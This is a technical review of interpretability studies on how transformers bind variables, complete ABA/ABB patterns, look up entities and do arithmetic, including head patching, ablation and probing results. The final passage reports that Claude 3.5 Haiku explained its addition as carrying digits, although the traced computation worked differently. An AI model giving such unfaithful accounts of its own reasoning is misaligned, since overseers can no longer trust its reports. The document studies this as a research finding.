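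Todd and colleagues wrote an ordinary program for each strategy to measure how many questions that strategy could solve. When copying was impossible, identity recognition and elimination together solved 67.8% of questions, averaged over sequences of different lengths, while the network solved 87.3%. Associativity could account for most of the gap, but the researchers did not isolate a mechanism for it. Some of the gap may also come from lucky guesses after elimination has narrowed the choices.

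The network has therefore learned a set of partial rules for arbitrary symbols, one of which is a heuristic that fails in some groups. These rules can reasonably be called symbolic, but they are not algebra, because a system that had learned the laws of groups would apply associativity as readily as the other laws, and this one does not. The training data may explain the difference. Only about 4% of training questions still required associativity after the simpler strategies were applied, whereas Wu and colleagues' network had to chain several steps to reach high accuracy.

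### What these networks can and cannot show

Both studies refute the claim that a network needs built-in symbolic machinery to learn binding, but neither shows that a model trained on ordinary text learns it in the same way. Both studies removed easy shortcuts from the training data, and Wu and colleagues' early experiments show that a network may learn such shortcuts when they are available. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) links the variety of the training data to whether a transformer learns a position-based shortcut or a general way of copying. Ordinary text contains many regularities that reward shortcuts, and nobody balances it to make them fail. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), which reports success on rules withheld from training, describes its result as "proof of possibility, not performance".

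A single trained network may not be typical of networks trained on the same data. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained identical two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers. All reached perfect accuracy in training, but they learned one of two procedures, depending on their initial weights. Networks that relied on both attention layers could sort much longer lists. Those that relied on one layer could not, and they failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers, which rarely occur in random data. When the task was to find the smallest number, the networks that used one attention layer generalised better. Wu and colleagues got similar accuracy curves from six runs but analysed the mechanism in only one, so the other five may work differently.

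One way to check is to extract the procedure a network has learned. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small trained transformers into programs in a simple language and removed every line that made little difference to the output. This reduced the program for finding the most frequent letter in a string from 16 million lines to three. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks could handle longer inputs than in training, and for none of the three on which they could not. This supports using longer inputs to test for a general procedure, but not for an exact one, because Huang and colleagues accept a program that matches the network on 90% of inputs. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it may contain simple programs for particular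 tasks.

Small networks can also lack mechanisms that large models have. Several pretrained models can infer from examples such as "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5" that they should add one to every sum. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce this in a three-layer transformer trained on a mixture of normal sums and sums with one added. The network got about half of each kind right, as if it could not tell from the examples which kind was needed. When the second kind had two added instead, the network often added one, which was wrong for both kinds. A small network's failure to learn something is therefore poor evidence that large models can't do it.

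*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that predictions from small artificial tasks largely held for models with up to 8 billion weights trained on real text, but these predictions concerned which architectures perform better, not which mechanisms they learn. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, found a few attention heads in pretrained models that bind variables in computer code, linking each use to its definition. Disabling the eight strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lowered its accuracy at filling in missing variable names in Python from 89.0% to 85.3%, while disabling eight random heads lowered it to 88.2%. The strongest heads contribute to the task, but the model can mostly do without them, so its binding is either more redundant than a small network's or works partly in other ways.

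A third approach is to train on ordinary text but change one thing about the training. Todd and colleagues found that their networks learned to copy before they learned identity recognition and elimination, and suggest that the later abilities build on copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used the third approach to test a similar idea in models with a billion weights. One model was trained normally, and another got no reward for predicting words that it could have copied from earlier in the text. The second model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences. But on 34 tasks that required a new answer, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it scored 22.1% when the examples never contained the answer, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. Strong copying was therefore not a precondition for learning these tasks.

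## How one large model completes an abstract pattern

Llama-3.1 70B completes 95% of ABA and ABB patterns made of random words, even though it learned from ordinary text rather than data built to require binding. Yang and colleagues traced how it does this in a February 2025 preprint, which calls the model Llama3-70B. ICML, a machine-learning conference, published a revised version that July. Both versions describe the same three groups of attention heads, but the revised one covers more models and tasks and is less definite that the mechanism is approximate.

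### Three stages on one prompt

The prompt is again

    iac ^ ilege ^ iac
    ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
    ks ^ ixe ^

and the right answer is "ks". On Yang and colleagues' account, the model reaches it in three stages.

1. Symbol abstraction heads, mostly in early layers, work at the third item of each complete line. At the second "iac", the head's query matches the key at the first "iac", because the words are the same, so that position gets most of the weight. A copying head would now bring over the word. This head brings over where the match stands in its line, namely first, and so marks the third item as an A. The same happens at the second "ptest".
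2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the final caret, where the model has to produce its answer. They put their weight on the third items of the complete lines and collect the marks there. Both marks are A, so the output amounts to "the next item is an A".
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also work at the final caret. Their query is the predicted A, which matches the first item of the incomplete line, and they copy the word that stands there, "ks".

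With ABB examples, the marks would be B and the retrieval heads would copy "ixe". The idea for the first stage came from the abstractor, a variant of the transformer. Its attention compares words but passes on learned vectors that do not depend on them. Llama's architecture has no such restriction, so any similar separation has to come from training.

In the third stage, something must mark "ks" as an A before the retrieval heads can find it, even though its line has no third item that it could match. Yang and colleagues assume that the model adds a vector for the variable at that position, as earlier research on binding suggests, but they do not test this. The mark might mean only "first item in the line", since A always comes first in these prompts and B second.

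### Separating the role from the word

A head that carries "A" and a head that carries "ks" would both help produce the right answer. To tell them apart, Yang and colleagues compared two prompts that have the same answer for different reasons.

| | Prompt 1 (ABA) | Prompt 2 (ABB) |
|---|---|---|
| First line | iac, ilege, iac | ilege, iac, iac |
| Second line | ptest, yi, ptest | yi, ptest, ptest |
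| Incomplete line | ks, ixe | ixe, ks |
| Right answer | ks | ks |

Prompt 2 swaps the first two items of every line. The experimenter copies a head's output from prompt 2 into prompt 1. If the head carries the word "ks", the model's answer doesn't change, because "ks" is the right answer to both prompts. If it carries the role B, the model should become more likely to answer "ixe", the second item of prompt 1, which is wrong for both prompts.

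The test for the retrieval heads keeps the same rule and swaps only the items in the incomplete line, so the two answers are "ks" and "ixe". Copying a word now moves the model towards "ixe", but copying a role has no effect.

The patching score measures how far the model moves:

s = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks", after patching) − (score of "ixe" − score of "ks", before patching).

Suppose the unpatched model gives "ks" 14 points and "ixe" 9, a difference of −5. After patching, they get 13.5 and 9.5, a difference of −4, so s = −4 − (−5) = 1. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these points, "ks" is about 148 times as probable as "ixe" before patching and about 55 times as probable afterwards.

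These invented numbers are close to the real scale. In the published version, the strongest symbolic induction heads score about 1 and the strongest symbol abstraction heads about half that. Wessel says that Yang and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 90%. The right answer was then at least nine times as probable as the other one, a gap of at least 2.2 points, so no single head would reverse the answer on a typical prompt. Yang and colleagues call the heads "causally sufficient", but only in the sense that changing them shifts the output in the predicted direction.

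The most informative result is that the middle stage exists. Any transformer that solves the task must carry information from the complete lines to the final caret, but it doesn't have to pass through a state that determines the answer's role separately from the word. The first pair of prompts is good evidence that Llama does pass through such a state.

Wessel changed whole answers in Gemma 2-2B by patching many heads at once. The patch came from a prompt with ten examples and an incomplete line, and went into a prompt with only that line. Replacing the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. The same incomplete line could therefore yield its first item or its second, depending on whether the patch came from an ABA or an ABB prompt. Patching the retrieval heads alone gave only 18% for ABA, so inserting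 the answer word does not explain most of the effect.

### Where the heads attend and what they carry

The attention patterns largely fit the account. At the third item of a line, the symbol abstraction heads attend more to the first item in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts. From the final caret, the symbolic induction heads attend more to the earlier third items, and the retrieval heads attend more to whichever item of the incomplete line is the answer. The abstraction and induction patterns are sharper for the second example than for the first, which suggests that an earlier example helps these heads.

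Yang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to find out what information the heads pass on. From each of 40 sets of words, they built four prompts, one for each combination of answer role (A or B) and answer word. The published version reports how well the similarities between the heads' outputs correlate with two sets of predictions, one for a head that passes on only the role and one for a head that passes on only the word.

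| Type of head | Correlation with role prediction | Correlation with word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The order is as predicted, but the two columns are not on the same scale. Even the retrieval heads, which supposedly carry the word itself, reach only 0.35 in the second column. This is partly because each prompt shares its answer word with just one of the 159 others, so a strong resemblance within those pairs barely affects the overall correlation. Compared with 0.35, the symbol abstraction heads' 0.24 is not small. The similarity tables for both supposedly abstract types of head also show bands where prompts share a word.

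Another analysis by Yang and colleagues helps show whether the marks are variables or just positions. It used four-item patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, in which the two can be distinguished. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads, which determine where these heads attend, correlated at 0.63 and 0.73 with a prediction based on position within the line, but at only 0.33 and 0.29 with one based on the preceding variable. The heads therefore seem to use position to find the right place, even if what they collect there is more abstract. A rule that did not tie roles to fixed positions would be a harder test.

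### Removing the heads

To check whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues ablated them one after another, starting with the highest patching score. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types of head. In the control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head from the same layer each time, and had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result.

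That control is fairly weak because it selects heads that do nothing for the task or even work against it. The published version adds a fairer control, ten runs with randomly chosen heads, which also required removing almost all the heads. But neither control shows that the heads are specific to abstract patterns, because ablating a head that the model needs for learning any task from examples would have the same effect.

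The preprint also uses only 20 prompts for patching and another 20 for ablation. The model has 5,120 heads, so with so few prompts some may rank highly by chance. The same score then determines which heads enter the attention and similarity analyses and how much weight each one gets, so the averages describe the heads that best fit the hypothesis. The published version uses 200 prompts for patching and 40 for ablation. It also includes only heads that pass a significance test, which keeps the chance of one or more false positives among all the heads below 5%.

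*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows why fresh prompts and matched controls matter. It examines how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights learn to label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". Gao and Gao confirmed every group of heads on new prompts and compared it with random heads from the same layers. About twenty heads carry a sentence's class to its label, a role much like that of the symbol abstraction heads. Yet ablating six heads that Gao and Gao had singled out did no more damage than ablating six random ones. Patching had identified a real function, but it was spread over so many heads that none of the six mattered much.

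Gao and Gao also measured how much of an effect passes from one stage to the next, by holding the later heads fixed while changing the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead inferred the links between their stages from the order of the layers and where the heads attend.

### Induction heads and function vectors

The symbolic induction head is named after the ordinary induction head, which was discovered earlier and continues repeated text. If "ks" was followed by "ixe" earlier and "ks" appears again, the ordinary head attends to the earlier "ixe" and raises its score. It cannot complete the third line of the example, where both words are new. But *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) recounts earlier suggestions that induction heads might also match abstract patterns.

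Yang and colleagues therefore checked whether they had just rediscovered induction heads. They gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attends from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Across all heads, this measure correlated at only 0.13 with the symbolic induction score, so they concluded that different heads perform the two functions.

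The second comparison was with the heads that produce function vectors. To compute a head's function-vector score, the experimenter shuffles the example answers in a prompt, replaces the head's output at the final position with its average over intact prompts, and measures how much probability the right answer regains. This score correlated at 0.82 with the score for symbolic induction, so Yang and colleagues treat the two kinds of head as essentially the same. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also describes symbolic induction heads as function-vector heads under another name.

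Both correlations need careful interpretation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) avoids correlations over all heads because most heads score low on every measure. It compares the top 2% of heads on each measure in 12 models, and finds no overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads in seven models and 5% to 15% overlap in the other five. But the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and many of them had been induction heads earlier in training. The two kinds are distinct, but more closely related than the correlation of 0.13 alone would lead one to think.

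The figure of 0.82 is partly expected, because both scores measure how a head's output at the final caret affects the answer to ABA and ABB prompts. It still matters for the ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated function-vector heads but spared the strongest induction heads, accuracy fell substantially across 19 ordinary language tasks. Removing symbolic induction heads would therefore probably impair much more than abstract pattern completion.

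Wessel tested the connection between the second and third stages by adding a function vector to Gemma 2-2B's residual stream on prompts without examples. This raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%, but the vector had to be 25 times its natural strength. At its natural strength, accuracy was only 2%. With the stronger vector and the symbolic induction heads ablated, accuracy was still 65%, so the vector can largely replace their output. With the retrieval heads ablated, accuracy fell to 13%, which supports the claim that the third stage uses what the second produces.

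### What "approximate" rests on

The preprint says that the model probably implements "an approximate version of these computations". The evidence is that the similarity tables show a trace of word identity. The outputs at the second "iac" and the second "ptest" differ, but they would be the same if they represented only the variable A.

The published version leaves the question open, mainly because of a new probing result. Yang and colleagues trained a probe to tell A from B using the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different words. It was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. The outputs therefore contain one component that identifies the role almost regardless of the words and another that depends on them.

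A mechanism that mixes information in this way can still be exact. A conventional program, for example, may keep a variable's name and value in the same record, provided that the step that needs the name reads only the name. Gao and Gao found something similar in their labelling task. The vector at each label holds both the class of the sentence and the identity of the label, but the class determines where later heads attend, and the identity determines what they copy. Replacing an example sentence with one of the opposite class shifted the difference in log probability between the two labels by 2.87, while replacing it with another sentence of the same class shifted it by only 0.08.

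Leaked information about the words matters only to the extent that it changes what the next stage does. Suppose a retrieval head scores the first item 5 points above the second, and the leak moves this lead up or down by 0.5. The first item's share of the weight on the two then varies only between 98.9% and 99.6%. If the lead is 1 point, the same leak moves the share between 62% and 82%. A leak of fixed size could therefore be harmless when the rule is clear but harmful when the evidence for it is weak.

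Wessel came closest to measuring this, though in smaller models. The experiment patched the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one example. The ten-example prompt either shared its words with the one-example prompt or followed the same rule with entirely different words. For ABA, the accuracies were:

| Model | No patch | Patch from same words | Patch from different words |
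|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama 3.1-8B, the words made no difference, although with 200 prompts the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. In Gemma and Qwen, a patch with different words achieved about 69% and 52% of the improvement, respectively. These heads therefore pass on some information that is specific to the words, and later layers use it. This is better evidence for approximate processing than the similarity tables, but it comes from two small models, not the one in which Yang and colleagues found the leak. In normal operation, the leaked information comes from the same prompt as the answer, so it may help more often than it hurts.

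### From leaked words to content effects

Yang and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the leak might explain some of the content effects in language models. They add that the brain may also process symbols approximately, since people show such effects too. In the published version, they pose both ideas as questions for future research.

The suggestion that leaked information causes belief bias is missing a step. In the ABA task, the leaked information is about the positions of random words, which are neither believable nor unbelievable. To cause belief bias, information about the words would have to push judgements specifically towards believable conclusions.

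Confirming the explanation would require finding the heads that carry the roles of the terms in a task with a content effect, such as judging syllogisms. Researchers could then measure how much information about the particular terms those heads carry, and check whether models whose heads carry more of it also show a larger content effect. The decisive test would be to remove the part of the heads' output that depends on the words and keep the part that encodes the role. If the explanation is right, the content effect should shrink, while accuracy on syllogisms with meaningless terms should stay the same. Removing a random part of the same size should change neither.

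A first check would be whether the model's mistakes on the ABA task recur with particular words, as they should if the leak causes errors. The published version compares correct and wrong answers only for roles. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads correlated with the role prediction at 0.63 when the model was right and 0.49 when it was wrong. Errors are therefore associated with a weaker representation of the role, which could have many causes besides leaked words.

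*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* offers a rival explanation, already supported by measurements of this kind, that places the problem in the final judgement rather than the variables. In two models examined closely, the residual-stream direction separating "valid" from "invalid" had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 with the direction separating true statements from false ones, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical. Across models and prompts, greater similarity went with a larger content effect, which is the accuracy advantage on problems where logic and belief agree. Adding a corrective vector to Qwen2.5-32B cut that advantage from 35 percentage points to 7 with no loss of overall accuracy. But the similarity cannot be the whole cause, since letting models reason in writing greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity.

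The two explanations are compatible, because content could enter both through the variables and at the judgement. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) more directly links a model's internal sensitivity to content with its behaviour, using everyday reasoning about situations such as someone bumping a lamp. Disrupting the model's content-sensitive neurons reduced its match with human answers more than disrupting neurons that represent more abstract information did. Nobody has yet run the corresponding test on symbol abstraction heads.

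### More models and more tasks

The published version extends the patching analysis to 12 more models. All nine models outside the GPT-2 family had significant heads of all three types, in the expected order of layers. The four GPT-2 models had few or no symbol abstraction heads and did badly on the task. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks acquire abstract reasoning "only by developing their own form of symbol processing". The word "only" was not in the preprint's version of this claim. The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong, because GPT-2 also differs from the other models in age, size and training data.

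The new tasks are letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet and verbal analogies. In the letter-string puzzles, the rule replaces either the last letter with its successor or the first letter with its predecessor. After two examples, Llama-3.1 70B was right 99.2% of the time on successors and 82.0% on predecessors. In the verbal analogies, the model has to supply a synonym or an antonym. It ranked the right word above the wrong one in 77.0% of synonym cases and 88.4% of antonym cases, where guessing would give 50%. The three types of head appeared again in the same order. For the letter strings, a further step followed retrieval, in which the model seems to change the letter into its successor or predecessor in the small networks of later layers.

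But the heads were not always the same. Yang and colleagues correlated the patching scores of all heads between the two rules of each task.

| Type of head | ABA and ABB | Successor and predecessor | Synonym and antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Noise weakens such correlations, especially for symbol abstraction heads, whose scores are small. But it cannot explain the correlation of −0.63, which means that heads with high scores for synonyms tended to have low scores for antonyms. Between tasks, the correlations for symbol abstraction heads were 0.20 or less. Wessel found a similar division in Gemma 2-2B, which used the same leading symbolic induction head and leading retrieval head for ABA patterns and letter strings, but different symbol abstraction heads for the first step.

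Llama-3.1 70B seems to use the same general steps for all these rules, but partly different components to carry them out for each rule, most clearly when the relation depends on what the words mean. A symbolic program would run one procedure for every rule and treat the rule as data.

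## Binding and arithmetic by several partial mechanisms

A program needs only one procedure to look up the value of a variable and one to add two numbers. In pretrained language models, researchers have instead found several partial mechanisms for each task. These mechanisms fail under different conditions, so the model's reliability depends on how well they compensate for each other.

### Vectors that mark a pair

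Suppose someone writes that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model can draw on its weights for the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text links Bob to Thailand, so the model has to store that link in its activations. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives both members of a pair a matching label. On their account, the vectors at the k-th name and the k-th country are

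f(name) + bₖ and g(country) + cₖ,

where f and g encode the words, and the binding vectors bₖ and cₖ depend only on k. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose binding vector matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B, an open model with about 30 billion weights. They estimated the difference between the second binding vector and the first by averaging over 500 samples with different names and countries. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should make Alice go with Thailand. It did, and accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Changing the names' vectors instead had the same effect. Changing both restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the labels matched again, and random vectors of the same length did almost no harm. (These figures correct for the model's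 tendency to favour whichever country comes later.)

The difference was averaged over many words, so its success is good evidence that the labels don't depend on content. The labels are less exact than addresses in a computer, though. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the model scored 88% when Feng and Steinhardt replaced its binding vectors with vectors from the same task, 80% with vectors from sentences about favourite fruits, and 71% with vectors from sentences about coloured shapes. Unlike computer addresses, two different binding vectors can be too similar for the model to tell apart. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one close to the other, accuracy dropped to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs.

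Models can also bind items without a shared label. In a multiple-choice task, a fine-tuned model with 13 billion weights stored the letter and text of each option together.

### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the test from two or three pairs to as many as 20 groups of items, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. A short version of their task is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. They found three mechanisms:

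- The positional mechanism works out that Tim belongs to the fourth group and retrieves the item there.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains "Tim" and retrieves the other item.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads straight to "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the question is who loves tea. A transformer processes "Tim" before "tea", so it cannot attach information about "tea" to "Tim" for the lexical mechanism to use. But when it reaches "tea", it can store a pointer to "Tim" there. The "tea" in the question then retrieves this pointer, which leads back to "Tim".

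Normally all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They saved the vector at the last position, just before the model retrieved the answer, and patched it into the run on the first text.

| What the patched vector indicates | Resulting answer in the first text |
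|---|---|
| The second group | jam |
| The group with "Ann" | ale |
| The word "pie" | pie |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the indicated position, as if the model represented that position only roughly. The mechanism weakened in the middle as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20. Adding filler sentences to the shorter lists to make the texts equally long changed little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text. This may be the same limitation that Feng and Steinhardt found, because the internal states for the middle groups increasingly overlap as the list grows.

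The reflexive mechanism fails when the item it points to is missing. If Ann loves cod in the second text but no cod appears in the first, the patched model does not answer "cod". Patching one layer later produces "cod", because by then the model has replaced the pointer with the word. This is unusually direct evidence of a pointer inside a language model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i:

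score(i) = w₁ × B(i) + w₂ × L(i) + w₃ × R(i).

B is a bell curve centered on the position that the positional mechanism indicates, and it is wider for positions in the middle. L is 1 for the group that the lexical mechanism indicates and 0 for the rest, and R does the same for the reflexive mechanism. The weights w₂ and w₃ also vary with the position. Fitted to Gemma 2-2B, the formula reproduced the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A version that put all the probability on the indicated position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. The bell curve alone scored about 0.76, so the comparison with 0.44 exaggerates the need for three mechanisms, although the other two still improve the fit considerably.

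Suppose, for example, that the positional mechanism gives the right group 2 points and its two neighbours 1.8 points each. If no other group matters, the right one gets a probability of only 38%. If the lexical mechanism gives the right group another 4 points, its probability rises to 97%. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. They suggest this may be why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

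### More bindings than the model can keep apart

The patching experiments measure which mechanism controls the answer, not how often an undisturbed model is right. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured accuracy directly by giving open models a list of pairs, then distracting text, then a question about one pair. Accuracy declined gradually as the list grew. The paper defines capacity as the number of pairs at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its single-pair level to the chance level of 4%. A model that recalls a single pair 98% of the time therefore reaches capacity when its accuracy falls to 51%.

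Among 11 models with up to 3 billion weights, capacity grew roughly with the number of weights to the power of 0.82, so a model ten times as large could hold about 6.6 times as many pairs. In a coarser test that included models of up to 12 billion weights, the median capacity was 3 pairs for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Capacity in the older Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs over a 29-fold increase in weights. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not test the largest models, whose capacity may be much higher.

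A gradual decline does not prove that the operation is inexact, because an exact lookup in a noisy memory would also get worse as the memory filled up. People also lose track of long lists, and they remember the beginning and end best, which is where the positional mechanism works best. However, the wording of a sentence should not affect an exact lookup once the system has understood who did what, and in many models the wording does affect the result.

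*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on the sentences "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The correct answer to "What does Bob prepare?" is "drinks". The question is difficult because "food" completes two statements at once, which encourages the model to record both at the same position. The open models tested scored close to chance, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, handled such sentences.

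Their experiments on Qwen3-32B suggest a reason for the failures. From a single position in a list of character descriptions, a probe could recover the traits of both the character being described and the one before. But the model used the information about the earlier character only for some purposes, such as working out who came after Alice. To find out who was tall, it went back to the original description. In a symbol system, any operation that can read the memory can use a stored binding, whereas in Qwen3-32B this depends partly on where and how the model has stored the binding. Bogdan and Lindsey leave open whether the newer models have removed this restriction or work around it.

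### Testing a condition and choosing an answer

Following a conditional rule requires two steps: testing whether the condition holds and selecting the matching answer. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for these steps in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B. Their prompts stated a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", gave eight examples, and ended with a new number. They took the vector at the last position of other prompts and patched it into a prompt with this rule and a number above 5, where the right answer is "dog". In some of those other prompts, "dog" and "cat" were swapped in the rule.

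| Source of the vector | Answer if it carries the condition | Answer if it carries the word |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, number not above 5 | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number above 5 | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number not above 5 | cat | dog |

In Gemma 3 4B, vectors from layers 20 to 22 almost always changed the answer according to the condition. With vectors from layer 23 on, the answer followed the word instead. The same separation appeared in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language, and the other narrowly missed the criterion at the layer the procedure selected. Gemma 3 4B also had a testing stage for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel or whether a number is 2, 3, 5 or 7. The model therefore seems to compute a truth value before it chooses a word. Thavarasa and Sukumar did not patch vectors between different kinds of condition, so the model may represent "true"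 differently for each kind.

They found no comparable mechanism for the second step, routing. In each model, they trained a direction in the residual stream that switched the answers "dog" and "cat" every time in new prompts, but it worked at most 1.3% of the time when the answers were "fox" and "owl". In Gemma 3 4B, the "dog" and "cat" direction worked nearly perfectly in Tamil and Chinese prompts that kept the two English words. They conclude that testing is modular but routing, under their probes, is not.

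The failed transfer in Thavarasa and Sukumar's study excludes a single reusable direction for routing at the places they examined, but it does not exclude a general procedure. They looked for the direction at the layer where the answer word starts to appear. Even an exact program holds a particular word once it has looked up the answer, and an edit that turns "dog" into "cat" would not turn "fox" into "owl". The models also answered correctly with "fox" and "owl", so whatever selects the answer can handle different words. Attention heads might, for example, use the truth value to find the right word in the rule.

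### Arithmetic by many small votes

Arithmetic relies on thousands of partial mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The feed-forward networks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these networks are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

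Each of these neurons responds to a pattern in the problem. Some respond to a range, such as subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to a number's remainder, for example when the first number is even, or to a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Many raise the scores of all answers that fit their pattern, while some only pass information to later layers.

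The votes for 226 − 68 might go as follows. Nikankin and colleagues report the range, but the other two patterns and the 2 points per vote are invented for illustration.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 155 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 188 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 157 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

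Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the most points, although no single vote identifies it. But 44 other numbers below 1,000 get 4 points, so a model needs many more votes to give 158 a high probability.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect the model's answers by removing all the neurons of one type, such as those that respond to an even first number. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fit the pattern because other types of neuron supported the same answer. In some cases, the neurons' effect was too weak. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score.

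Llama 3 8B solved 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications. There are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, far more than the 3,200 important neurons, so the model has not stored each sum in its own neuron. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced another method or were being replaced by one. But the small network that learned to follow chains of assignments acquired a general mechanism in a sudden second jump.

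Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons as heuristics, but they defined the categories themselves and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a pattern by 60%. A more uniform procedure could lie behind these patterns. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that records both size and position around a circle. They propose that the models add numbers by rotating them, as on a clock. To add 6 and 9 on a dial with ten digits, where each step is 36 degrees, you add 216 degrees and 324 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

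The two accounts may partly describe the same computation, since a neuron that responds to one position on such a dial would look like a heuristic for a last digit. Both groups studied GPT-J, an older open model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found components that build the helix for the sum and others that read the answer from it. But GPT-J solved only 23% of the additions in Nikankin and colleagues' test, so even if it uses a uniform procedure, it carries it out far from exactly.

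### A rough sum and a last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced addition in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its neurons with a larger set of artificial units called features, which are often easier to interpret, and followed the connections between them. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

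This method needs no carrying. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is 3 away from the rough sum of 92, while 85 is 7 away. If the model in effect picks the closest one, its answer is right whenever the rough sum is off by less than 5. Within that limit, two mechanisms that cannot solve the problem separately could together give the exact answer.

When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation did not match the computation, because the same features as before were active while it produced "95". Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and that its own method of adding developed separately during training.

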